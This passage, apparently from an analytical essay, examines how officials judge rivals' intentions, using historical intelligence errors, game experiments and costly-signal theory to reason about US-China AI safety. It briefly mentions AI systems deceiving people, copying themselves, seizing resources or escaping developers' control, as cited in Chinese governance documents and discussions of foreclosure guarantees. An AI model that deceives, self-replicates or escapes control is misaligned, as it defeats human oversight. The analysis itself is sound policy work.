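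The programme continued even after there was good evidence of it. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied its existence, though Politburo papers show he knew about it. Leitenberg adds that Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev too, so even an honest answer from him might have been wrong.

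In this case, an official who assumed the worst in 1975 would have been close to the truth. Racing still would not have been the right response, because a new American germ arsenal would have protected nobody from anthrax, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Vaccines, antibiotics and a few more intelligence analysts would have reduced the risk at little cost. Western governments neglected these for years and were lucky that no attack came.

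### What Moscow believed about American biological weapons

The Soviet Union made the opposite error by suspecting its rival of continuing a programme that had ended. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its agents and munitions in front of American and foreign journalists. Many people in the Soviet programme still believed, or at least heard from their superiors, that the Americans were secretly continuing it.

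Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the Soviet belief that American biological weapons work continued survived. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, while workers were converting them to cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings at which KGB officers told them that the American work continued, supposedly in universities and private companies, where visitors would not find it. An American military journal had also published an article in 1970 about weapons that might target particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers may have read it that way.

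Through a double agent, the FBI and the Army fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme until mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas which suggests that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the false reports might have led a government that had already decided to cheat to make more anthrax.

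It is also unclear whether the top leaders believed the story. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended. But the Soviet programme had domestic backers, such as Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He wanted money for modern biology and had learned that weapons attracted more funding than medicines. Claims of an American threat were useful to people like him whether or not they were true. Because people can use claims about a rival to win support inside their own government, an American official who reads Chinese accusations about American AI cannot be sure that anyone senior in Beijing believes them.

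Soviet intelligence never found the suspected secret American programme, despite having more than 20 years to do so. This should have made its analysts much less confident that the programme existed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst in Moscow was initially 90% sure that it existed, and thought her colleagues had a 20% chance each year of finding it if it did. If the programme existed, the chance of 20 years without a discovery would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If it didn't, the chance would be 100%. Her odds that it existed should therefore have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 0.1 to 1, a probability of roughly 9%. An analyst who explained each failed search by assuming better concealment would not have made this calculation.

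The West could not have corrected its own error in the same way, because it was no longer searching seriously. If an agency has almost no chance of finding a programme, failing to find one is no evidence of compliance.

### Iraq before 2003

American officials had better reasons to suspect Iraq than most people now remember. According to Davis, Iraq had made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,250 litres of anthrax before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq itself said it had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready for use by the end of 1990. United Nations inspectors believed that Iraq had preserved its ability to make such weapons until at least 1995, and Davis wrote in 1999 that they had "no confidence" that it had abandoned the programme.

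In 2002 the American government assumed, with little recent evidence either way, that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction and was making more. Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons after the invasion, told Congress that analysts had lacked "ground truth" because the United States had few sources inside Iraq (PBS 2004). Saddam Hussein also wanted the world to think he was better armed than he was. He believed such weapons had helped Iraq in its war with Iran, which his officials still regarded as their main enemy in the region.

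The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Illicit Weapons Gone Since Early '90s, CIA Says* (2004) reports that Iraq had not made or possessed weapons of mass destruction for more than a decade. Duelfer's investigators concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of them if sanctions ended, but they found no written plan and no staff or infrastructure for doing so. The Americans had therefore been wrong about his conduct, though partly right about his intentions.

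In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments before the war. It blamed poor collection, serious analytical errors and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions (Salon (2005)). Unstated assumptions can inflate an estimate without anyone noticing. Suppose an analyst begins at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, because of Iraq's past. She then receives three ambiguous reports, perhaps about trucks or purchases, and gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 because she already believes Iraq is armed. Her odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. If the reports were equally likely whether or not Iraq was armed, she should have stayed at 80%. An official who hears only the 97% will think new evidence supports the old suspicion, but the increase comes entirely from the analyst counting that suspicion again with each report.

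A high starting estimate may well have been reasonable, given what Iraq had done before 1991. But the decision to invade required much more than suspicion, and the war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors also proved little, given the security motive that Coe and Vaynman describe. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that the commission considered American intelligence on North Korea and Iran not much better than on Iraq.

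### Soviet warheads and Soviet reactors

All the cases so far are about whether a state had a weapon. Soviet nuclear safety is closer to the official's question about AI, because it is about how carefully a state handled something everyone knew it had. No Western government expressed its assumption as a number, so the errors are harder to measure.

American officials worried in the early 1960s that Moscow might not have firm control over its nuclear warheads. They talked publicly about the electronic locks on American weapons, partly hoping that the Soviets would copy them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many people feared that warheads would go missing.

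Outsiders then found mostly reassuring evidence, and the worst fears proved wrong. A special directorate of the Defence Ministry guarded stored warheads, separately from the units that would fire them. By the middle of 1992 Moscow had brought the short-range weapons stationed in other republics back to Russia. Nobody has confirmed any theft or accidental nuclear explosion of a Soviet warhead. However, several Soviet submarines sank with nuclear weapons on board, and much of the evidence comes from the officers who were responsible for the weapons.

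The Soviet state was careless with civilian reactors, which attracted less alarm abroad. Western engineers knew that many Soviet reactors lacked the strong containment buildings common in the West, but not that inserting the control rods in the type used at Chernobyl could briefly increase the reaction instead of slowing it. Soviet specialists saw this in a 1983 test, but the authorities did not fix it or properly warn the operators. They had also kept quiet about a serious accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Radiation sickness killed 28 workers and firefighters within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Sweden detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident.

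Assuming that the Soviets resembled the Americans would not have helped an American judge Soviet nuclear safety. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium, so the assumption would probably have made him too pessimistic about Soviet warheads. It would probably also have made him too optimistic about Soviet reactors, because most American civilian reactors had containment buildings.

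Soviet leaders probably took more care to prevent the theft of warheads than to prevent leaks because they feared theft more. A split between a careful military and careless civilian ministries is a weaker explanation, since the unreplaced filter at Sverdlovsk was in a military plant. A stolen warhead could have started a war or threatened the leadership itself, whereas a leak mostly endangered workers and people who lived nearby. Zilinskas describes an earlier accident that fits this pattern. In the 1930s, a weapons researcher unknowingly carried plague to Moscow, where he and two other people died. The authorities moved his institute to an island, and after Sverdlovsk they moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan. In both cases they continued the work farther from the city.

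AI in China could show a similar split, because the rules Chan describes focus on politics. A company that tests its chatbot thoroughly for forbidden speech may be much less careful with an in-house model that can break into computers, so the official needs a separate estimate for each kind of danger.

### Comparing the cases

The biological and nuclear safety episodes each have two rows, because each contained two assumptions with different results.

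| Programme | What the other side assumed | What proved true | Direction of error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany was racing and perhaps ahead | An experimental reactor that never worked, and no bomb in prospect | Too pessimistic | Helped to start the American bomb project |
| Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | 50 to 200 ready to launch | 10 to 25 on the revised estimate, probably fewer | Too pessimistic | A larger missile build-up |
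| Soviet biological weapons | Broad compliance with the treaty | A secret programme at 40 to 50 facilities | Too optimistic | Years of weak defences |
| American biological weapons | A secret programme continued | The United States had closed it | Too pessimistic | Helped to justify the Soviet programme |
| Iraqi weapons, 2003 | Hidden stocks and active programmes | No stocks or production since the early 1990s | Too pessimistic | A war |
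| Soviet warheads | Possibly weak controls | Central custody and no confirmed theft | Too pessimistic | Small |
| Soviet civilian reactors | No exceptional danger | A known flaw that the authorities had not fixed | Too optimistic | Neighbours unprepared for Chernobyl |

In the pessimistic errors about Germany, Soviet missiles and Iraq, analysts inferred what the rival was doing from what they knew of its capabilities or aims. The Soviet and Iraqi leaders also encouraged the error by exaggerating their own strength. The optimistic errors arose where outsiders were paying little attention and the state had hidden its failures. These explanations leave out how analysts think, but experiments are better evidence of that than famous failures are.

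The assumption was too pessimistic in five of the seven rows, but the table doesn't show that worst-case assumptions are wrong 71% of the time. Merging the two biological rows, or splitting Iraq into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, would change the count. Four of the rows are also about the same state, so they are not independent.

Fame distorts the sample even more. Suppose governments made 100 such estimates and got 10 badly wrong. If half of the bad errors became famous, but only 2% of the sound estimates did, historians would remember five failures and about two successes. The famous cases would then suggest an error rate above 70%, when the true rate was 10%. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

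The direction of the errors is no more reliable, because a list of solved cases probably contains too few rivals who cheated and got away with it. An overestimate that leads to a war usually gets an official inquiry, but historians cannot write about a programme that is still secret. In four of the five episodes, outsiders learned most of the truth only after the state had lost a war or collapsed. The missile gap is the exception, because satellites could photograph launch sites. Three Russian military laboratories from the old biological programme were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

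A single well-documented case can still refute a certainty. The Soviet Union signed a weapons treaty and broke it on a huge scale for about 20 years, so an official in Washington would be wrong to put the chance that China hides dangerous AI work at 0. Putting it at 100% would be just as wrong, because Iraq had no banned weapons even though it had made them before, hoped to make them again and obstructed inspectors.

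## Experiments and archival studies on how people judge rivals

Historians remember the estimates that went badly wrong, so famous cases are a poor guide to how people normally judge a rival. Experimenters can put hundreds of people in the same situation and record what each does, while archival researchers can read thousands of routine documents to see what officials paid attention to before anyone knew who was right.

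### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a situation close to the official's problem. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technological race. 340 people finished the experiment. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

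The cost of unsafe development came at the end, when a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was:

setback risk = maximum risk × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. We can calculate from these rules how much the players needed to trust each other. The table gives the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round. Its last column shows how often the real players chose unsafe development from the second round on.

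| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | None: unsafe always pays more | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 3% | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, even a small chance that the rival would play safe made safety the better of these two plans. But people chose unsafe development as often as they did at 60%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose safety more often at 90%. They had also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose unsafe development, but they found no clear link.

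The players may have ignored the difference because they could mix safe and unsafe moves, which made an occasional unsafe move tempting at every level of risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

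The best predictor of a player's next move was the opponent's last one. For a player who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, was weaker. It appeared clearly only after rounds in which both players had played safe, and in a simpler analysis the players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

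Different payoffs from the ones the researchers chose would probably have changed the 56%, so it is not an estimate of how often governments would neglect safety. The players had a few pounds at stake, and a setback hurt only the winner. They also saw the rival's choice after every round, whereas the official in Washington rarely sees what a Chinese developer does about safety. If people tend to match the conduct they see, she may act on her beliefs about what the developer is doing, so it is important to know how people form such beliefs.

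### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the race with seven AI language models, collecting 60 player records for each. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human share over the same rounds was 56%.

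GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the opponent's last move carried only 7% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48% for people. Individual people also varied much more than copies of most models did. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high, while people's choices barely changed with the risk.

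When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious one, the unsafe share rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

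An analyst who asked a language model to play the Chinese government could therefore get almost any answer by changing the model or a sentence in the prompt. The results are not evidence about the models' developers either, so Gemini's risky play in a game does not show that Google is careless.

### Judging a proposal by its source

People often like a proposal less when they learn that an adversary made it, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The share was 80% among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% among those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

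In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested how people judged real peace proposals from an ongoing conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

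The second study also found that Israeli Jewish hawks, but not doves, thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for the adversary. Sharing a nationality with the government was not enough to make hawks trust its proposal. An American official who dislikes Anthropic's politics might discount its safety proposals in the same way, even though the company is American.

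Some of this discount is reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that an opponent's support for a proposal is information when people are unsure what the proposal is worth. How large the discount should be depends on how informative that support is. Suppose a pedestrian would give the nuclear plan an 80% chance of being fair to the United States if analysts had written it, and a 44% chance if Gorbachev had. Her odds fall from 4 to about 0.8, so she is treating Gorbachev's name as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one fifth. That would be right only if he were about five times as likely to offer a plan that was unfair to the Americans as one that was fair.

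This is plausible if every Soviet gain is an American loss, but less so if both sides would benefit from having fewer missiles pointed at them. Maoz and McCauley, in *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, surveyed 550 Israeli Jewish adults and found that those who saw the conflict in such zero-sum terms were more opposed to compromise. The survey cannot show which attitude came first. The official has more reason to be suspicious of a Chinese proposal because of its source when it concerns chip exports than when it concerns keeping AI systems from escaping, since both countries want to prevent an escape.

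### Whether reassurance works

An adversary can also try to change minds by making a sacrifice. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested how members of the American public respond to this, using two survey experiments about the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. People who least needed reassurance changed their minds most, so a sacrifice meant to reassure pushed opinions further apart.

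The researchers saw this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people readily accept evidence that fits their outlook and resist evidence that doesn't. But a widening gap is weak evidence of bias by itself. Suppose two unbiased Americans agree that Iran is three times as likely to make a concession if it is sincere than if it is not. After the concession, one raises her estimate that Iran is sincere from 5% to 14%, and the other raises his from 50% to 75%. The gap between them grows from 45 points to 61, although both tripled their odds. To detect bias, a researcher has to compare people who began with the same belief, or check whether everyone's odds changed by the same factor.

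### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the best-known example of a leader who was not reassured by a rival's friendly acts. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, analysed what Dulles said about the Soviet Union in more than 400 public documents. He scored thousands of statements on four scales: how hostile Soviet policy was, how successful it was, how strong the country was, and how good or bad the country was in general.

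Holsti found almost no connection between how much hostility Dulles saw in the Soviet Union and his general opinion of it, which suggests that he wasn't judging the country by its behaviour. When Dulles saw less hostility, he tended to see more weakness and failure. In 1956, for example, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles put this down to economic need and suggested that the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons. Political psychologists call this way of thinking the *inherent bad faith model*, in which a person assumes that the rival is hostile and explains away any friendly act as weakness or a trick.

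In probability terms, this reasoning gives a friendly act a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that the act is equally likely whether or not the rival is acting in good faith. Nothing the rival does can then raise the estimated chance of good faith, even if that chance started above 0. A ratio of 1 can be correct for a particular act, because a hostile state may also cut its army to save money, but it is a mistake to apply it to every possible act.

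It is also a mistake to count both an act and its absence as evidence of bad faith. Suppose the official thinks there is a 25% chance that China takes AI safety seriously and a 30% chance that it will announce a pause this year. She would see a pause as a trick and lower her first estimate to 20%. To be consistent, she must raise it to about 27% if no pause comes, because the two possible new estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, have to average 25%. If she would lower it whether or not a pause comes, she should lower it now or admit that her reading of the evidence is wrong.

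Holsti's study is limited because it coded Dulles's public statements, and a secretary of state who wants Congress and allies to keep paying for defence has reasons to sound suspicious. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a similar habit in how he spoke about Soviet peace moves and disarmament, but this is also evidence about his speeches. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* concludes that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union, though not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

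The study of Dulles also covers only one man, so comparisons with other leaders are needed to show how common his way of thinking is. In 1981 Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr re-examined the model by comparing him with John F. Kennedy and Henry Kissinger. An official in Washington should be slow to assume that her Chinese counterpart reasons like Dulles. That assumption would be hard to disprove, because she could dismiss any friendly Chinese response as insincere.

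### What leaders and intelligence services look at

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied a wider set of officials in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) to learn which evidence they used to judge an adversary's intentions. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports about three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and American views of the Soviet Union during Ronald Reagan's second term.

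She compared three explanations. The first was that officials look at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. The second was that they look at military capabilities, especially changes in them. The third, her own, was *selective attention*, the idea that leaders and intelligence services notice different things because of their personal beliefs and the work their organisations do. The documents strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two.

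Leaders relied on their existing beliefs, their theories about how states behave and their personal impressions of the other side's leaders. They gave great weight to *vivid* information, which is concrete and emotionally engaging, such as that from a face-to-face meeting. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, leaders often ignored their own experts' evaluations. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* found that intelligence organisations concentrated more on changes in the adversary's military capabilities. They spend much of their effort collecting data on weapons, so they know those data best.

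Each habit can be defended. A leader may learn something in a meeting that satellite images can't show. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that intelligence analysts have good reasons to be wary of speeches, because leaders bluff and deceive, but that discounting what leaders say has growing problems.

If the same pattern holds for AI, the president will judge Chinese intentions largely by his impression of Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, while the intelligence agencies will count chips and data centres. Neither kind of evidence covers safety conduct, so the official may have to ask specifically for evidence about testing.

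### Why a biased belief can still be true

These studies don't show whether people exaggerate how hostile or careless their rivals are, because none of them compared people's beliefs with what the rival was really doing. Yarhi-Milo says explicitly that she did not examine whether the officials judged their adversaries correctly, and Holsti allowed that a leader's image of another state may or may not be accurate.

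Dulles's explanation of the 1956 troop cuts, for instance, was at least partly right, since Nikita Khrushchev did want to save money and planned to rely more on nuclear missiles. Someone with a fixed belief in Soviet bad faith would also have been right about the biological weapons treaty in 1975, when better-informed people were wrong, but they would have been just as confident if Moscow had complied with the treaty.

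An official who learns that an adviser is biased should ignore his opinion rather than adopt the opposite one. If the adviser would call Chinese developers careless whatever they did, she can learn nothing about China from his opinion or his bias.

Most biased advisers still respond to evidence a little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the official gives Chinese developers a 25% chance of being careful, and another adviser calls them careless 95% of the time when they are careless and 80% of the time when they are careful. If he calls them careless, her estimate that they are careful falls only from 25% to 22%. If he calls them careful, it rises to 57%, because he would rarely say so unless he had seen something persuasive. The official can therefore learn a lot when a known hawk is reassured or a known dove is alarmed.

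### Expert forecasts

An expert forecast could combine much of this evidence in one number, but forecasts of how carefully Chinese or American developers will behave are much harder to find than forecasts of AI progress. Forecasting surveys on AI usually cover when systems will reach some level of ability. The official can't learn from a predicted date for human-level AI whether a company will test its systems before then.

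Experience with other rivals also suggests caution. In one of the serious blunders listed in *Bias and Blunders in American Studies on the USSR*, a panel of highly qualified experts agreed that the Soviet Union could not soon both match the United States in strategic weapons and raise its standard of living. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts. On average, the forecasts were less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

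Forecasters can improve if they learn how accurate they were, so the official should ask them questions whose answers someone can later check. For example, she could ask whether a named Chinese developer will publish results from outside testers before it releases its next flagship model. Forecasts about what the company tests in secret are more relevant to her decision, but experts could be wrong about those for years without anyone noticing.

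## Government statements, laws and costly commitments as evidence

Experts can only guess what a Chinese developer tests in secret, but they can read the Chinese government's published speeches, guidelines and laws. Officials in Beijing can read American ones just as easily. Both governments know that the other is reading, so each has to ask whether a rival that was racing would have said or done the same thing.

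### Why reassuring words are weak evidence

Suppose Xi Jinping announces that Chinese developers will put safety first. He wants Washington to believe him whether or not he means it. If he does, American restraint would make China safer, and if he doesn't, it would make the race easier to win. In the one-move game at a danger of 20%, a state that races expects −1.8 if its rival races too and −1.0 if its rival holds back. Sincere and insincere governments therefore both gain from sounding careful. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar point in 1990 about promises to cooperate in a Stag Hunt.

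Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard example, though they think such talk has some value. A rival that hears officials stress the same goals for years may learn something about their priorities. Regular meetings also give governments a place to negotiate stronger commitments and to find out whether the other side believes their assurances.

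A statement is more informative if only one type of government would want to make it. For example, admitting that a Chinese AI system had escaped its developers' control would embarrass Beijing, so a government that cared only about its image would keep quiet.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can also back its statements by taking on a cost. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to do this, tying one's hands and sinking costs. Kai Quek added two more in 2021, instalment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in when the state bears the cost and whether it can avoid or recover it by keeping its word.

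| Signal | When the state pays | If it keeps its word | Possible AI safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A promise of outside testing that voters would punish a government for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | It pays all the same | Scrapping a half-finished training run |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | It pays all the same | Years of funding for a testing agency |
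| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit of chips abroad, which it loses if it skips the tests |

Quek's own examples are military. A state that builds a base in an ally's territory pays a sunk cost for construction and then instalments for maintenance. A state that builds bomb shelters recovers part of the cost if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die.

A sunk cost can distinguish a careful state from a reckless one only if it is larger than the reckless state's gain from being trusted and no larger than the careful state's. Suppose a careful state would gain 6 if its rival trusted it, and a reckless state would gain 4. Both would accept a sunk cost of 3, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a state accept it. Only the careful state would accept a sunk cost of 5, so a rival that sees a state accept it can infer that the state is careful.

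If the reckless state's gain rises to 10, because a trusting rival would let it take a permanent lead, neither a sunk cost nor an instalment can separate the two states. The careful state will still spend no more than 6, and the reckless one would spend that too. But a penalty of 12 for breaking a promise would take nothing from the careful state, while the reckless one would end up at −2 if it cheated. The reckless state would therefore have to refuse the promise or keep it. A deposit of 12 that a state loses if it cheats has the same effect.

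Andrew Kydd's account of reassurance similarly requires a gesture large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, and small enough that a trustworthy state would dare to. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade West Germany would have wanted to keep those tanks. The larger Soviet cut of 1956, which Dulles dismissed, was a weaker signal because a hostile government could have made it without much sacrifice.

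Time is the scarce resource in AI. Delaying all of a country's largest training runs for several months would be a greater burden on a state that cares only about winning than on one that also values the extra safety, whereas writing a long safety document would burden both about equally.

### Power may shift and types may change

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry about a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let one country get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but a rival might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it.

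They call the policy "restraint", but "non-aggression" is a less confusing name because the policy concerns what a country does to others with its AI systems, whereas safety conduct concerns how carefully it develops and handles them. A country could test every system thoroughly and then use the best one to dominate its neighbours, or it could mean no harm to anyone and still let a dangerous system escape.

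The *power shift problem* is that a signal sent today has to remain convincing in a future where the sender is much stronger. A sum that looks large now may be trivial to a country that AI has made rich. This means that sunk costs and instalments cannot prove non-aggression. Any state on its way to dominance wants to avoid a preventive war, and an aggressive state wants to avoid one even more because it expects to gain more from dominance. It will therefore bear any such cost that a peaceful state would bear.

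Promises are only slightly better evidence. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, which a country can later recover. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely and forfeit them if it attacked anyone. It is unclear how large this deposit would have to be and when the United States should get it back, and an aggressive United States might be able to take it back by force.

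The *type shift problem* is that most signalling models give each state a fixed type, while real governments change. Suppose a perfect signal proves that China's government is careful today, but each year there is a 10% chance that it turns reckless for good. The chance that it is still careful is 90% after one year and 59% after five. New signals would help, but a bigger signal today would not. Patell and Guest see the problem as one reason for regular diplomacy.

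They also discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make aggression impossible instead of only discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. But developers don't yet know how to make a system refuse reliably, and a system that refuses might still help build a successor that complies. A rival would also have to believe that the systems it knows about are safe and that there are no others. Secret systems are just as hard to rule out when judging a state's safety conduct, since a secret project would have no published tests.

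In other ways, the two problems are milder for safety conduct. Voters who don't care about promises to Beijing may care a lot if an AI system damages an American power grid, so a president who promises careful testing has more to lose by breaking his word. A change of type is also less of a worry over the next year than over decades, as is the realist argument. The exception is again a state that believes a short sprint would give it a permanent lead. Such a state would agree to almost any pause that it could secretly break.

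A signal also doesn't have to produce certainty. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse that advantage. A modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent a war. Similarly, the official in Washington only needs enough confidence in Chinese restraint to pass her trust threshold.

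### A worked sequence of updates

All the numbers in the next example are invented. The official starts with a probability of 0.40 that China will hold back over the next year. She then sees a speech on AI safety, a binding domestic rule and a costly pause that outsiders can observe.

| Evidence | Probability if China will hold back | Probability if China will race | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
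|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Domestic rule | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| Costly, visible pause | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.83 |

She starts with odds of 0.67 and multiplies them by 1.2, 1.5 and 4, in any order, to reach 4.8. The pause changes her estimate the most. On its own it would raise her probability from 0.40 to 0.73, while the speech and the rule together would raise it only to 0.55.

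But the three items may not be independent. Suppose Chinese leaders made one decision to hold back, and the pause, the speech and the rule all followed from it. Once she has seen the pause, the speech and the rule add no further evidence, and she should stop at 0.73.

Her estimate rises even less if the same cause could also have led a racing government to take these steps. For example, Beijing might have ordered all three as a campaign to look responsible before a summit. A government that will hold back might run such a campaign with a probability of 60%, and a racing one that wants a trade deal might run it with a probability of 30%. The whole package would then have a ratio of 2, and her estimate would rise only to 0.57. Her original ratio of 4 for the pause was too high because she had not considered the summit as a motive. With the payoffs she used earlier, an estimate of 0.83 favours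 full restraint, while 0.73 and 0.57 favour insured restraint.

The absence of a signal can also be informative, as with a missing safety report. Using the table's numbers, her estimate would fall from 0.40 to 0.12 if there were no speech, but only to 0.36 if there were no pause.

### What Chinese officials have said and required

China's top cyberspace regulator updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. The 2025 version warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could lead AI to acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The September 14, 2026 update added that AI is increasingly capable of deception, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026).

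The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It is better evidence of what Chinese regulators fear than of what Chinese companies do. In her earlier calculation, the official gave a 30% chance that China's leaders see a loss of control as a near-term danger. If worried leaders are twice as likely as unworried ones to approve such a document, the framework raises that chance to about 46%. Her estimate of Chinese restraint rises less, from 25% to about 33%, because even worried leaders might race.

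A government racing to develop AI could also publish a framework like this to impress other countries. A suspicious reader in Washington would point out that China's foreign ministry made its "fearmongering" accusation on the day of the update. A more trusting reader would reply that regulators and diplomats have different jobs, and that the regulator didn't have to mention deception.

In July, Xi told a national AI conference that "we should ensure that AI is always under human control." He then objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint reads as criticism of the American ban on exporting the best chips to China. Xi may therefore have raised safety because China wants to catch up. Even a leader who cared only about chips would have reason to combine the two points, since talk of shared dangers makes the export ban look petty. Still, Xi's words also guide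 Chinese officials, so they may have more effect inside China than an ordinary diplomatic statement. Kyle Chan told the Los Angeles Times that loss of control has been appearing more often in official speeches and documents. Much of that increase may be officials repeating Xi, in which case it is not additional evidence.

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in his September 13 article in state media that AI could threaten Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it. Fear for the regime could explain all of these concerns. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Party would naturally dislike an AI that undermined its rule. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees a problem that requires an international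 agreement, particularly while it thinks it is behind.

Remler's objection is stronger against hopes for a treaty than against hopes for careful testing, because such testing would serve Beijing's own interests. A better reason for doubt is that a security minister gains money and authority when his colleagues feel threatened, so he might have written the same article even if the leadership as a whole were unworried.

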